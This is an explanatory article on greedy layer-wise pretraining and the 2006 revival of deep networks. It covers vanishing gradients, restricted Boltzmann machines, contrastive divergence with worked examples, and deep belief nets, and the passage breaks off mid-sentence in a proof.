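# Greedy layer-wise pretraining and the 2006 revival of deep neural networks: did it help optimisation or generalisation?

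## What made deep networks hard to train before 2006

Greedy layer-wise pretraining prepares a neural network with several layers for training by first training the layers one at a time from the bottom up, each with the layers below it frozen. The resulting weights become the starting point for fine-tuning, in which all the layers train together on the final task. Groups in Toronto and Montréal introduced the method in 2006, mainly as unsupervised pretraining, which uses the inputs without their labels. Most researchers had avoided deep networks until then. Deep networks then did well at recognising handwritten digits and retrieving documents, and these results helped revive interest in neural networks generally.

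Researchers have disagreed about why pretraining helped. Ordinary training may have been failing on deep networks until pretraining made it succeed. Or it may have worked well enough on the training examples, and pretraining led to solutions that do better on new ones. Telling these explanations apart requires some idea of how a network learns and what used to go wrong when it had many layers.

### Networks, gradients and two kinds of error

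In a layered network, the input, such as the 784 pixel values of a small image, feeds a first layer of units. Their outputs feed a second layer, and so on up to an output layer, which gives the answer. The layers between the input and the output layer are called hidden layers, and in 2006 a network with more than one or two of them counted as deep. Each connection has a number called its weight. A unit multiplies each incoming value by the weight on that connection, adds up the products and the unit's bias, a constant, and applies a fixed function to the sum *a*. In the 1980s and 1990s this was usually the logistic function, σ(*a*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵃ), which rises in an S shape from 0 to 1 and equals ½ at *a* = 0.

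Training means finding good weights. It usually began with random initialisation, meaning small random weights and no pretraining. The network computes its outputs for a set of examples with known answers, and the training objective, a single number, measures how far off those outputs are. Gradient descent calculates how a tiny change in each weight would change the objective, moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the objective, and repeats.

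Backpropagation finds all those responses in one backward sweep. In Ballard's (1987) formulation, each unit *j* has an error signal δⱼ, and the weight from unit *i* to unit *j* changes by η δⱼ sᵢ, where sᵢ is the output of unit *i* and η is the learning rate, which sets the step size. For an output unit that produced *s* when the correct output was *d*, the signal is (*d* − *s*) · *s*(1 − *s*). A hidden unit has no correct output to compare against, so its signal is the sum of the signals of the units it feeds, each multiplied by the connecting weight, with the whole sum multiplied by the unit's own *s*(1 − *s*). This last factor is the slope of the logistic curve at the unit's current output, and it causes much of the difficulty in training deep networks.

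Gradient descent only moves downhill, so it stops at a local minimum, which may not be the lowest point. Tesauro (1992), in *Practical Issues in Temporal Difference Learning*, listed this among the limits on what such networks could learn. Where the descent stops depends on the starting weights, and the set of starting weights that lead to the same minimum is called that minimum's basin of attraction.

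Training error is measured on the examples used for training, while test error, the one users care about, is measured on examples held out from training. A large network can have a low training error but a higher test error because it may overfit, meaning that it fits accidents of its training examples that do not recur. Tesauro saw this in networks that learned backgammon from a fixed set of expert positions, where extra hidden units stopped helping once the networks reached a certain size.

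### The vanishing gradient

Consider five logistic units in a row, each feeding the next through a single weight. Let *e* be the error at the output of the fifth unit. To get back to the first unit, the signal passes five slopes and four weights:

δ₁ = *e* · σ′(*a*₅) · *w*₅ · σ′(*a*₄) · *w*₄ · σ′(*a*₃) · *w*₃ · σ′(*a*₂) · *w*₂ · σ′(*a*₁)

The slope σ′(*a*) equals *s*(1 − *s*), which peaks at ¼ when *s* = ½. If every weight is 1, then δ₁ is at most *e* · (¼)⁵ = *e*/1024, or just under 0.001 of the original error. With ten units, the limit is about a millionth. The fifth unit's signal can be as large as *e*/4, so at these limits its weight changes 256 times faster than the first unit's, assuming both weights have equal inputs.

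This assumes the best case, in which every unit is at the steepest point of its curve. A unit whose output is 0.95 has a slope of 0.0475, and five such units in a row pass back only about one four-millionth of the gradient.

Larger weights do not easily fix the shrinking gradient. A weight of 4 would exactly cancel a slope of ¼, but large weights also tend to push units towards the flat ends of the curve, where the slope is far smaller. If the slopes stay near ¼ and the weights exceed 4, the gradient grows at every layer instead and explodes. In a network with wide layers, each unit sums over many such paths, so the size of the gradient also depends on the spread of the starting weights. A higher learning rate does not help much either, because a step big enough to move the lowest layer would be far too large for the top ones. The gradient is correct but too small in the lower layers to change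 them much in a reasonable time, so they stay close to their random starting values.

Schmidhuber (2013), in *My First Deep Learning System of 1991*, credits the analysis of the vanishing gradient problem to his student Sepp Hochreiter's 1991 thesis. Hochreiter studied recurrent networks, whose units feed their outputs back into the network at the next time step. Over a hundred time steps, such a network amounts to a hundred-layer network with the same weights in every layer, so the gradient shrinks severely even when the network is small.

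Ballard had already seen the symptom in an ordinary network on a very simple task. The network had to match each of four input patterns, each with one of its four bits switched on, to the corresponding output pattern. Backpropagation needed 256 iterations with one hidden layer of four units, and more than 4,096 with three such layers. (Ballard reports in the results section that the deeper network eventually converged, about 20 times more slowly, but writes in the conclusion that it did not converge at all.) The deeper network failed, or nearly failed, to learn its training set, and overfitting cannot explain this because the task had no test examples.

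### What researchers believed, and on what evidence

By 2006, researchers generally believed that adding more layers did not improve neural networks. In a paper from Montréal that year, *Greedy Layer-Wise Training of Deep Networks*, Bengio, Lamblin and colleagues wrote that experimenters had generally found deep networks "not better, and often worse" than networks with one or two hidden layers. They added that little had been published about this because the result was negative.

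The only source they cite for the finding is Tesauro's 1992 paper, which does not support it because Tesauro compared networks with no hidden layer and one hidden layer, but never tried two. Tesauro and Sejnowski made a more relevant comparison in an earlier paper, *A 'Neural' Network that Learns to Play Backgammon*. They trained networks on positions that a human expert had scored, then played them against Gammontool, a Sun Microsystems program. A network with two hidden layers of 24 units won 59% (±3 points) of its games, and one with a single layer of 24 won 57% (±5 points). On test positions, both chose the expert's move about 54% of the time. These results are decent evidence that networks with two hidden layers were "not better", at least in backgammon, but they are no evidence that deeper networks were "often worse".

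The rest seems to have been common experience that people passed on without publishing. There is no strong reason to doubt it. Schmidhuber, who does not usually side with the Montréal group on questions of history, also recalls that experiments had shown deep networks to be hard to train by the early 1990s. But if the failures mostly went unpublished, so did their training errors, and the older record cannot settle whether deep networks typically failed to fit their training examples or fitted them and then did badly on new ones.

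Convolutional networks, which Yann LeCun and colleagues trained by backpropagation from 1989, were an exception to the received view. Each unit in these networks takes input from a small patch of the image, and the same weights are used at every position. In slides from August 2006, LeCun (2006) wrote that backpropagation trains deep architectures "reasonably well", and better if they have some structure of this kind. He listed handwriting, faces and general objects as tasks on which structured deep networks beat shallow methods. On the same slide, he asked whether the problem of training deep architectures was solved and whether backpropagation could cope with lots of layers, and he answered no, in capitals.

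Long short-term memory (LSTM), introduced in 1997, was the exception among recurrent networks. Its memory cells keep their contents through a self-connection of weight 1, so an error signal can travel back through many time steps without shrinking. Schmidhuber describes LSTM networks as the first purely supervised deep learners. The difficulty of training deep networks therefore applied mainly to plain feedforward networks in which every unit connects to every unit of the next layer, the kind the 2006 papers addressed.

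### Why anyone wanted depth

If one hidden layer did as well as three, it made sense to use one. The reason to keep trying deeper networks was that some functions can be expressed far more compactly with many layers than with few. Bengio and colleagues illustrate this with the parity function, which takes *d* bits and returns 1 if an odd number of them are on, and 0 otherwise. The table below shows their counts, with a last column added for the size at 64 bits. That column is only a guide to scale, because the notation O(·) gives the rate of growth and ignores constant factors.

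| Model | Parameters needed for parity of *d* bits | Scale at *d* = 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine with Gaussian kernel | O(2ᵈ), and as many examples | about 10¹⁹ |
| Network with one hidden layer | O(*d*²) | 4,096 |
| Network with O(log₂ *d*) layers | O(*d*) | 64 |
| Recurrent network | O(1) | does not grow with *d* |

A support vector machine with a Gaussian kernel, a leading method of the time, classifies a new point by a weighted vote among stored training examples, with nearby examples counting most. This works badly for parity (whether the number of "on" bits is odd or even), because flipping any single bit reverses the answer, so a point's nearest neighbours are all in the other class. A network with one hidden layer can compute the parity of *d* bits with *d* hidden units. The first switches on when at least one bit is on, the second when at least two are, and so on,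 and an output unit alternately adds and subtracts their values. Each hidden unit needs *d* weights, so the layer needs *d*² in total. A deep network can instead find the parity of each pair of bits, pair up the results and repeat, which for 64 bits takes 63 small identical calculations in six rounds. A recurrent network reads one bit at a time and keeps a running answer, so it can use the same few weights for an input of any length.

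The difference between deep and shallow *networks* here is smaller than the first row of the table suggests, because going from *d*² to *d* is not an exponential saving. Bengio and colleagues base their case for an exponential gap on results about logic circuits. Some functions, such as multiplying two *d*-bit numbers, need only about log *d* layers of *d* elements each, but may need on the order of 2ᵈ elements if limited to two layers. A model with that many elements may also need an impractical number of training examples.

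Bengio, Courville and Vincent (2012) later made the argument more generally in *Representation Learning*. In a deep network, higher layers reuse what lower layers compute, and the number of paths from input to output, each a different way of reusing the parts, can grow exponentially with depth. They also expected higher layers to learn more abstract features.

These results about what a network can represent show that compact deep solutions exist for certain functions. They leave open whether gradient descent would find those solutions, and whether recognising a handwritten digit is at all like computing parity. But they gave researchers a reason to look for better training methods, because if depth was useful in principle, the training method might have caused the poor results in practice.

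### Training by layers before 2006

The idea of building a deep network in stages predates 2006, though who deserves credit for it is somewhat disputed. To speed up the slow three-layer network, Ballard broke it up into autoencoders, networks trained to reproduce their input after passing it through a hidden code. One small autoencoder learned a code for the input patterns and another learned a code for the output patterns. A third, twice as wide, took both codes as input and learned to reproduce them, which linked input to output. No error signal had to cross more than one module. The arrangement converged about as fast as the network with a single hidden layer, though it had twice as many connections as the three-layer network.

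Ballard's stacked modules differed from later greedy layer-wise pretraining in that they trained at the same time and influenced each other in both directions. The upper module's influence on the lower ones grew as its own error fell. Ballard froze none of the modules and added no final fine-tuning stage. The evidence came from the same four-bit patterns.

*The Cascade-Correlation Learning Architecture* (Fahlman and Lebiere, 1990) described a supervised method that started with a minimal network and added hidden units one by one. Central to the method was freezing each unit's incoming weights once the unit was in place, which made it a fixed feature detector that later units could build on. The method trained every unit for the final task, so it needed labels from the start.

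The closest forerunner of the 2006 recipe is probably the history compressor, a stack of recurrent networks that Schmidhuber presented in 1991 in *Learning Unambiguous Reduced Sequence Descriptions*. The bottom network learned, without labels, to predict its next input. When its predictions stopped improving, the procedure froze its weights and placed a second network on top. The second network received only the inputs that the first had failed to predict, along with the times at which they occurred. No information was lost, because the first network could regenerate the inputs it had predicted correctly. But the second network's sequence was shorter, and events that had been far apart in the original could be close together in it, so error signals had to travel through fewer steps.

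Hochreiter compared the stack with the conventional algorithm on a task that required telling apart long strings with similar endings. The conventional algorithm failed completely, while the stack succeeded within a few hundred thousand training sequences. On another task, where relevant events lay 20 time steps apart, conventional training made no progress in over a million sequences, but a variant with just two networks usually needed fewer than 5,000. This second result is more striking, but the variant trained its two networks together, which makes it less like pretraining than the stack. Schmidhuber later recalled a 1993 experiment spanning 1,200 time steps in which the unsupervised stack made a previously infeasible supervised task possible.

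Most of the ingredients of greedy layer-wise pretraining existed before 2006. Researchers had trained recurrent networks on sequences one level at a time with unsupervised learning, freezing the lower levels, and then applied supervised learning. There was still no comparable method for plain feedforward networks.

### Two explanations of why pretraining helps

Ballard and Schmidhuber both thought depth impeded the error signal, and both dealt with this by shortening the signal's path. Bengio and colleagues adopted this explanation. They argued that unsupervised pretraining mostly helps by placing the weights "in a region near a good local minimum", which gradient descent can then reach.

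The optimisation explanation is that pretraining lets training reach a lower value of the training objective than it would from random initialisation. If this is right, pretraining should lower training error when the network and fine-tuning are kept the same. Test error should also fall, because the network has learned its training examples better. Bengio and colleagues accepted that poor optimisation should show up as high training error.

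A large network can usually fit its training set in many ways, some of which do much better than others on new data. According to the generalisation explanation, pretraining leads to the better ones. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2010), in *Why Does Unsupervised Pre-training Help Deep Learning?*, wrote that pretraining guides learning into the basins of attraction of minima that generalise better. Those minima need not be any lower. This view is also called the regularisation explanation, after the general term for measures that restrain overfitting. It predicts lower test error at the same training error, or even at a higher one.

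Suppose, as an invented example, that a network trained from random initialisation ends with 3% training error and 8% test error. If the pretrained version reaches 1% and 6%, the gap between the two errors is still 5 points, and the lower training error accounts for the whole improvement in test error, as the optimisation explanation predicts. If it reaches 4% and 6%, it fits the training examples less well but does better on new ones, which only the generalisation explanation predicts. If it reaches 1% and 3%, both the training error and the gap have fallen, and both explanations are right. The balance between the two effects may also vary with the width of the network and the size of the training set.

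Training error, the percentage of training examples that a network misclassifies, is a coarser measure of optimisation than the objective that training lowers. Two networks can both classify every training example correctly while one has reached a much lower value of the objective, so a tie at 0% training error does not show that the two are equally well optimised.

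## Training a single layer: the restricted Boltzmann machine

Greedy pretraining needs a way to train one layer of weights without labels or an error signal from the layers above. Geoffrey Hinton's group in Toronto used the restricted Boltzmann machine (RBM), a two-layer probabilistic model that Paul Smolensky had introduced in 1986. Its visible units hold the data, for example one pixel each, and its hidden units learn to detect features of the data. Every visible unit connects to every hidden unit, and each connection has a single weight that works in both directions. The machine is called "restricted" because units within a layer have no connections to each other. A general Boltzmann machine allows such connections, which make it very slow to train.

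Each unit in an RBM is randomly either on or off. A logistic unit in an ordinary network outputs a number between 0 and 1, and in an RBM that number is the probability that the unit switches on. The RBM defines a probability for every possible image, and training raises the probability of the training images. This objective involves only the inputs, so an RBM can do well on it and still learn features that are useless for telling digits apart.

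### Energy and probability

Write *vᵢ* and *hⱼ* for the states (0 or 1) of visible unit *i* and hidden unit *j*, *bᵢ* and *cⱼ* for their biases, and *wᵢⱼ* for the weight between them. Each joint state of the two layers has an energy:

E(*v*, *h*) = − Σᵢ *bᵢvᵢ* − Σⱼ *cⱼhⱼ* − Σᵢⱼ *vᵢhⱼwᵢⱼ*

A positive weight lowers the energy when both of its units are on, and a negative weight raises it. Low energy means high probability:

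p(*v*, *h*) = exp(−E(*v*, *h*)) / Z

The normalising constant Z is the sum of exp(−E) over every joint state, and it makes the probabilities add up to 1. The probability of an image, p(*v*), is the sum of p(*v*, *h*) over all hidden states.

An RBM with two visible units, one hidden unit, weights of 1 and −1, and zero biases has only eight joint states, so the whole calculation fits in a table.

| Visible units | exp(−E), hidden unit off | exp(−E), hidden unit on | p(*v*) |
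|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0.220 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 2.718 | 0.409 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 0.368 | 0.151 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 0.220 |

Here Z is 9.086, the sum of the eight middle entries. An RBM with 784 pixels and 500 hidden units has 2¹²⁸⁴ joint states. Algebra removes the sum over one layer, but Fischer and Igel, in *Training Restricted Boltzmann Machines*, show that the amount of computation still grows exponentially with the size of the smaller layer. That leaves 2⁵⁰⁰ terms, far too many to add up.

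### Why the conditional distributions are simple

Although Z is out of reach, it is easy to find the probabilities of the hidden states for a given image. Fix the visible units and collect the terms that belong to each hidden unit:

−E(*v*, *h*) = Σᵢ *bᵢvᵢ* + Σⱼ *hⱼaⱼ*, where *aⱼ* = *cⱼ* + Σᵢ *vᵢwᵢⱼ*

The exponential of a sum is a product, so exp(−E) splits into a factor that depends only on the image and one factor exp(*hⱼaⱼ*) for each hidden unit. The image's factor and Z both cancel when we divide by the total over all hidden states. Each remaining factor involves a single hidden unit, which makes the hidden units independent of one another once the image is fixed. The factor for unit *j* equals 1 if the unit is off and exp(*aⱼ*) if it is on, so

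p(*hⱼ* = 1 | *v*) = exp(*aⱼ*) / (1 + exp(*aⱼ*)) = σ(*aⱼ*)

The same argument with the layers exchanged gives p(*vᵢ* = 1 | *h*) = σ(*bᵢ* + Σⱼ *hⱼwᵢⱼ*). A connection between two hidden units would add a term containing both their states, so p(*h* | *v*) would no longer factorise into a separate term for each hidden unit.

The formula for the hidden units is the same one that a layer of logistic units computes in an ordinary feedforward network, so the weights of a trained RBM can serve unchanged as starting weights for such a network.

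### The gradient is a difference of two correlations

Training follows the gradient of the log-probability of the data, or log-likelihood. For a single image,

log p(*v*) = log Σₕ exp(−E(*v*, *h*)) − log Z

The derivative of −E with respect to *wᵢⱼ* is just *vᵢhⱼ*. Differentiating the first term therefore gives the average of *vᵢhⱼ* over hidden states, each counted according to its probability given the image. Differentiating log Z gives the same kind of average over all joint states of the model. Averaged over the training set, the result is

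∂ log p(*v*) / ∂*wᵢⱼ* = ⟨*vᵢhⱼ*⟩ under the data − ⟨*vᵢhⱼ*⟩ under the model

The angle brackets denote an average. Because the states are 0 or 1, each average is how often the two units are on together, which the RBM literature calls their correlation. A weight grows if its two units are on together more often when training images drive the hidden units than when the model generates its own images. The rule uses only the states of the two units the weight connects, so it doesn't depend on an error signal that could vanish while passing back through a stack of layers.

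Estimating the first correlation takes one pass from the image to the hidden units. The second requires samples from the model's own distribution, which usually come from a Markov chain, a random process in which each state depends only on the one before. In an RBM, the chain uses alternating Gibbs sampling, which switches between sampling all the hidden units given the visible ones and all the visible units given the hidden ones. After enough steps, the chain reaches equilibrium, where its states occur with the probabilities that the model assigns to them.

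The chain may need a great many steps to reach equilibrium, and Carreira-Perpiñán and Hinton, in *On Contrastive Divergence Learning*, point out that no foolproof test exists for whether it has. Hinton (2002), in *Training Products of Experts by Minimizing Contrastive Divergence*, considered a second problem serious. Even good samples give a very noisy estimate of the gradient, because they come from all over the model's distribution. The amount of noise also depends on the weights, and this pushes them away from noisy regions even where the true gradient is zero, which Hinton compares to sand gathering on the still parts of a vibrating sheet of tin.

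### Contrastive divergence

Hinton's solution was to start the chain at a training example and stop it after one step. For each example, the procedure is as follows:

1. Set the visible units to the example, compute each hidden unit's probability and switch the unit on or off at random accordingly.
2. Compute the visible units' probabilities from those hidden states. This is the reconstruction.
3. Compute the hidden units' probabilities again, this time from the reconstruction.
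4. Change each weight by η(⟨*vᵢhⱼ*⟩ under the data − ⟨*vᵢhⱼ*⟩ under the reconstruction), where η is the learning rate.

If the model were perfect, a chain started from the data would keep producing states distributed like the data. Any systematic drift in the first step therefore indicates an error in the model, and the update reduces that drift. The noise is also much lower, because each reconstruction resembles the example it came from. Hinton likens this to matching patients with controls in a clinical trial.

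The procedure uses random states in some places and probabilities in others, as Hinton (2010) recommends in *A Practical Guide to Training Restricted Boltzmann Machines*. Using probabilities reduces noise and is mostly harmless, but the hidden states in step 1 must be binary. A hidden unit that passed on its exact probability could carry much more than one bit of information about the image, and limiting it to one bit strongly regularises the model.

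Suppose one update of the small RBM from the table starts with the input (1, 0). The hidden unit receives 1 × 1 + 0 × (−1) = 1, so it switches on with probability σ(1) = 0.731. If it does, the visible units receive 1 and −1, and the reconstruction is (0.731, 0.269). The hidden unit then receives 0.731 − 0.269 = 0.462, so its new probability is σ(0.462), or about 0.613.

| Weight | Product under the data | Product under the reconstruction | Change, as a multiple of η |
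|---|---|---|---|
| *w*₁ (starts at 1) | 1 × 0.731 = 0.731 | 0.731 × 0.613 = 0.448 | +0.283 |
| *w*₂ (starts at −1) | 0 × 0.731 = 0 | 0.269 × 0.613 = 0.165 | −0.165 |

With a learning rate of 0.1, both weights move further from zero, to about 1.028 and −1.017. If the biases stay at zero, the probability of (1, 0) rises from 0.409 to 0.414. The biases have a similar update rule, which uses the states of single units instead of products. A real run repeats these updates many times. Hinton and Salakhutdinov (2006), in *Reducing the Dimensionality of Data with Neural Networks*, trained most of their layers for 50 passes through the data, updating the weights after every 100 examples.

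### What the shortcut loses

We can also check the approximation on the small RBM, because the table contains everything needed to compute the exact gradient. The model's correlations are 0.409 for the first weight and 0.151 for the second, so the true gradient is +0.322 and −0.151. Contrastive divergence gives +0.283 and −0.165 if the hidden unit switches on, and +0.481 and −0.250 if it stays off. The averages, weighted by the probability of each case, are +0.336 and −0.188. Both have the right sign, but the second is about 25% too large, and averaging over more random draws would not remove the error.

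The rule approximately minimises a different quantity, also called the contrastive divergence, which is the distance from the data's distribution to the model's minus the distance from the reconstructions' distribution to the model's. Hinton measured both distances by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero only when two distributions are identical. The subtraction cancels the intractable average over the model. Because changing the weights also changes the reconstructions, an awkward term remains, which the rule ignores.

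Hinton tested how much this mattered on 100,000 random RBMs with eight visible and four hidden units, small enough for exact calculation. An update almost always reduced the contrastive divergence. In another 1,000 such networks, the log-likelihood fell in only two. But Sutskever and Tieleman (2010) proved in *On the Convergence Properties of Contrastive Divergence* that the update is not the gradient of any function, and they constructed a penalty term that makes the learning cycle for ever.

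Carreira-Perpiñán and Hinton showed that for almost every data distribution, contrastive divergence converges to different weights than exact maximum likelihood does, but in their experiments this bias was usually very small. With six visible and four hidden units, the choice of starting weights affected the final fit much more than the bias did. In another test on 3 × 3 patches of handwritten digits, a short run of exact maximum-likelihood training after contrastive divergence removed the remaining bias.

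Fischer and Igel got a less reassuring result when they trained an RBM with 16 hidden units on 4 × 4 patterns of bars and stripes. With one-step contrastive divergence, the log-likelihood rose at first and then steadily fell. As the weights grow, the units' probabilities approach 0 or 1, the chain barely moves in one step, and the approximation gets worse. Taking more steps helped, as did a well-chosen penalty on large weights. Nobody can compute the log-likelihood of an RBM of practical size, so this kind of decline could easily go unnoticed.

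This probably matters less for pretraining than for building an accurate model of the data. In *Training Restricted Boltzmann Machines using Approximations to the Likelihood Gradient*, Tieleman got better results by keeping the chains running between updates instead of restarting them at the data. Hinton recommends that version in his guide for modelling the data's distribution, but considers one step good enough for learning features, because the features then keep most of the information in the input. Hinton and Salakhutdinov also varied the learning rate, the penalty on large weights and the length of pretraining, and saw no significant difference after fine-tuning. They concluded that the precise weights do not matter as long as pretraining finds "a good region" to start from. This is consistent with pretraining helping either optimisation or generalisation.

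*A Fast Learning Algorithm for Deep Belief Nets* (Hinton, Osindero and Teh, 2006) shows that an RBM is equivalent to an infinitely deep directed network with the same weights at every level. It also reports that contrastive divergence fails when applied directly to a deep network whose layers have different weights, because such a network takes far too long to settle even with the data held fixed. An RBM's hidden units need no settling time, which is a good reason to train one layer at a time.

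### Matching the data without copying it

Each update involves a reconstruction, so it is natural to assume that an RBM learns to reconstruct its input accurately. That is the aim of an autoencoder, which the Montréal group tried as an alternative building block. In the supplement to their paper, Hinton and Salakhutdinov explain that an RBM has a different aim, which is to make the reconstructions as a group follow the same distribution as the training images. The condition, for every image A, is

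P(A) = Σ_B P(B) · P(A | B)

where P(B) is how often image B occurs in the training set and P(A | B) is the probability that B's reconstruction comes out as A. Suppose the training set contains just two images, a 3 and an 8, equally often, and each comes back as itself half the time and as the other half the time. The reconstructions are then half 3s and half 8s, so the condition holds for both images. Yet half of the individual reconstructions are wrong, which an autoencoder's objective would penalise heavily.

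The distinction matters most when there are more hidden units than inputs. An autoencoder with a single hidden layer of this size can copy each pixel and learn nothing useful. Hinton and Salakhutdinov used 1,000 hidden units for 784 pixels and reported that this caused no problem, because an RBM is not trained to copy its input.

Contrastive divergence blurs this difference somewhat. If every reconstruction were identical to its input, the two correlations would match and the weights would stop changing, even if the model's distribution fitted the data badly. Hinton noted in 2002 that a slow-moving chain can make the contrastive divergence small in this way. In practice the reconstructions tend to be good. For example, an RBM with 500 hidden units, trained on 16 × 16 images of digits, reproduced them almost perfectly. Hinton later advised using reconstruction error to monitor training but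 not trusting it.

### Real-valued inputs and word counts

Binary visible units suit black-and-white images. The simplest way to handle grey levels is to scale each value to between 0 and 1 and treat it as a probability, which Bengio and colleagues call a way to "cheat". This works well for handwritten digits, whose pixels are mostly close to black or white, but much less well for photographs or financial data.

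Gaussian visible units handle such inputs better. They can take any real value, and the energy changes to

E(*v*, *h*) = Σᵢ (*vᵢ* − *bᵢ*)² / 2 − Σⱼ *cⱼhⱼ* − Σᵢⱼ *vᵢhⱼwᵢⱼ*

when each input has been scaled to a variance of 1. The squared term keeps *vᵢ* near its bias, while the hidden units that are on pull it up or down. Given the hidden states, *vᵢ* follows a normal distribution with variance 1 and mean *bᵢ* + Σⱼ *hⱼwᵢⱼ*. The rule for the hidden units stays the same, and so does the update for the weights. The learning rate has to be much smaller, however, because a real-valued reconstruction has no upper limit and one very large value can produce a huge update. For the first layer of a network trained on patches of face images, Hinton and Salakhutdinov used a rate of 0.001 and 200 passes through the data.

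Documents need another kind of visible unit. Hinton and Salakhutdinov described each news story by the proportions of the 2,000 commonest word stems in it, and treated a story of N words as N draws from one distribution over those stems. A softmax gives the model's probability for stem *k*, where *aₖ* is the total input that the stem's unit receives from the hidden units, plus its bias:

*pₖ* = exp(*aₖ*) / Σₘ exp(*aₘ*)

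The probabilities add up to 1, so making one word more likely makes the others less likely. The learning rule is the same, but the weight from a word to a hidden unit must be N times the weight in the other direction, where N is the number of words in the story. For example, a word that makes up 5% of a 100-word story occurred five times, so it should count five times towards the hidden unit's input. Multiplying 0.05 by 100 restores that count.

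The choice of visible unit can determine whether pretraining helps. Bengio and colleagues compared binary and Gaussian visible units for real-valued inputs in networks with two hidden layers. One task was to predict the next month's return on a cotton futures contract from past returns. The test error was 43.0% without pretraining, 45.0% after pretraining with binary units and 35.8% with Gaussian units. On Abalone, a standard dataset, the mean squared errors were 4.2, 4.47 and 4.19, in the same order. On both tasks, pretraining with binary units did worse than random initialisation, and pretraining with Gaussian units gave a clear gain only on the cotton data.

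## Stacking layers: the greedy algorithm and what its proof guarantees

The Toronto group stacked RBMs to solve a problem in generative modelling, not classification. The aim in generative modelling is to produce images like the training images. In *A Fast Learning Algorithm for Deep Belief Nets*, Hinton and colleagues wanted to train belief nets with many hidden layers. Hinton's *An efficient way to learn deep generative models* defines a belief net as a directed graph without cycles whose nodes are random variables, some observed and the rest hidden. In a belief net for images, the units in the top layer switch units in the next layer on or off at random, with probabilities set by the weights, and so on down to the pixels.

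Such a net poses two problems, inference and learning. Inference means working out which hidden states probably produced a given image, and learning means adjusting the weights to make the net more likely to generate the training images. The weight from hidden unit *j* down to pixel *i* should change in proportion to *hⱼ*(*vᵢ* − *pᵢ*), where *pᵢ* is the probability of pixel *i* being on given the hidden states. Learning therefore depends on inference, because this rule needs hidden states drawn from the posterior, their distribution given the image.

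### Explaining away

Posteriors are hard to work with because causes that are independent beforehand become dependent once their effect is known. Hinton and colleagues illustrate this with a house that jumps because of either an earthquake or a truck hitting it. Each cause is a logistic unit with a bias of −10, so the odds against it are e¹⁰, or about 22,000, to 1. The unit for the jump has a bias of −20, and each cause adds 20 to that unit's input. One cause alone brings the input to 0, which gives the house an even chance of jumping. The last column of the table follows from Bayes' rule.

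| Earthquake | Truck | Probability beforehand | Chance of a jump | Probability given a jump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | about 1 | 2 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.005% |
| yes | no | 4.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.5 | 49.995% |
| no | yes | 4.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.5 | 49.995% |
| yes | yes | 2 × 10⁻⁹ | about 1 | 0.005% |

Given a jump, each cause has a probability of 50%, but the two almost never occur together. Evidence of an earthquake "explains away" the jump, so there is no longer a reason to suspect a truck. Treating the causes as independent would put the chance of both at 25%, about 5,500 times too high.

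We can list every combination of two causes, but a layer of 500 hidden units has 2⁵⁰⁰ combinations. In a deep net, the posterior over the first hidden layer also depends on the probabilities that all the layers above assign to its states, so we can't learn the bottom weights properly without knowing the weights above them. Sampling methods could deal with this, but very slowly. Variational methods replace the true posterior with a simpler distribution, often one that treats the hidden units as independent. Hinton and colleagues objected that this approximation can be poor, especially in the deepest layer, and that all the weights still have to be learned together.

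### A prior that cancels the dependence

The posterior is proportional to the likelihood, p(*v* | *h*), times the prior, p(*h*), which is the distribution of the hidden states before any image is seen. For logistic units, the likelihood is

p(*v* | *h*) = exp(Σᵢ *bᵢvᵢ* + Σᵢⱼ *vᵢhⱼwᵢⱼ*) / Ω(*h*), where Ω(*h*) = Πᵢ (1 + exp(*bᵢ* + Σⱼ *hⱼwᵢⱼ*))

For a fixed image, the numerator splits into one factor per hidden unit. The denominator Ω(*h*) does not, because each of its terms combines all the hidden units, and this causes explaining away. But if the prior is proportional to Ω(*h*) · exp(Σⱼ *cⱼhⱼ*), then Ω(*h*) cancels and the posterior factorises exactly. Hinton and colleagues call this a complementary prior. In the house example, such a prior would make earthquakes and truck collisions coincide far more often than chance, by just enough to offset the negative correlation between them once the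 house has jumped.

Multiplying this prior by the likelihood gives the joint distribution of an RBM, so an RBM's hidden units have a complementary prior built in. A directed net can get the same prior from extra layers above the first hidden layer. Suppose there are infinitely many, alternately the size of the visible layer and the size of the hidden layer, with the same weights between every pair. Generating an image from the top down then involves the same steps as alternating Gibbs sampling in an RBM, and a long enough run produces the same distribution of images. Inference runs upwards through the same weights, one layer at a time, and is exact. (Some likelihoods have no complementary prior. Hinton and colleagues derive the general form of those that do.)

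The infinite net gives another view of contrastive divergence. Each weight occurs at every level, so its gradient sums contributions from all levels. Most terms cancel, leaving the difference between two correlations that is used to train an RBM. Contrastive divergence ignores the contributions from the higher levels. In the lecture slides *Neural Networks for Machine Learning*, Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues argue that these contributions average out to nearly zero while the weights are small.

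### The greedy algorithm

Training an RBM amounts to training an infinite net under the constraint that all its layers share one set of weights. The greedy algorithm relaxes this constraint one layer at a time:

1. Train an RBM on the data. This gives the first weights, *W*₁.
2. Freeze *W*₁, both for generating images from the first hidden layer and for inferring that layer's states from an image.
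3. Pass every training image up through *W*₁ and record the hidden layer's response.
4. Train a second RBM with these responses as its data. This gives *W*₂.
5. Freeze *W*₂ and repeat for as many layers as desired.

The result is a deep belief network, a generative model whose top two layers have undirected, symmetric connections between them, while each lower layer receives directed connections from the layer above (Hinton, 2009, *Deep belief networks*). To generate an image, we run Gibbs sampling in the top RBM until it reaches equilibrium and then make one pass down to the pixels. We use the upward connections only for inference.

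A second RBM still has something to learn because the first RBM's hidden units are independent only for a given image. In the lecture slides' example, one image switches four hidden units on with probabilities 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1, and a second image does so with probabilities 0.1, 0.1, 0.9 and 0.9. Averaged over both images, each unit is on half the time, so independent units would show the pattern 1, 1, 0, 0 with probability 0.5⁴, or about 0.06. The actual probability is about 0.33. (The slide gives 0.215 because it miscalculates 0.9⁴.) The second RBM learns such regularities in the averaged responses, which the first RBM's prior captures imperfectly. Hinton and colleagues compare the procedure to boosting, which trains a series of simple models and gives more weight to the examples earlier models got wrong. The greedy algorithm instead gives each new model a different representation of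 the same examples.

### Why adding a layer cannot make the model worse

After step 4, the upper layers no longer provide a complementary prior for the first hidden layer. Inference through *W*₁ is then only approximate, and it is not obvious that the model as a whole has improved. The proof that it has uses a lower bound on the log-probability of an image. Let Q(*h* | *v*) be the distribution over the first hidden layer that *W*₁ gives, and let

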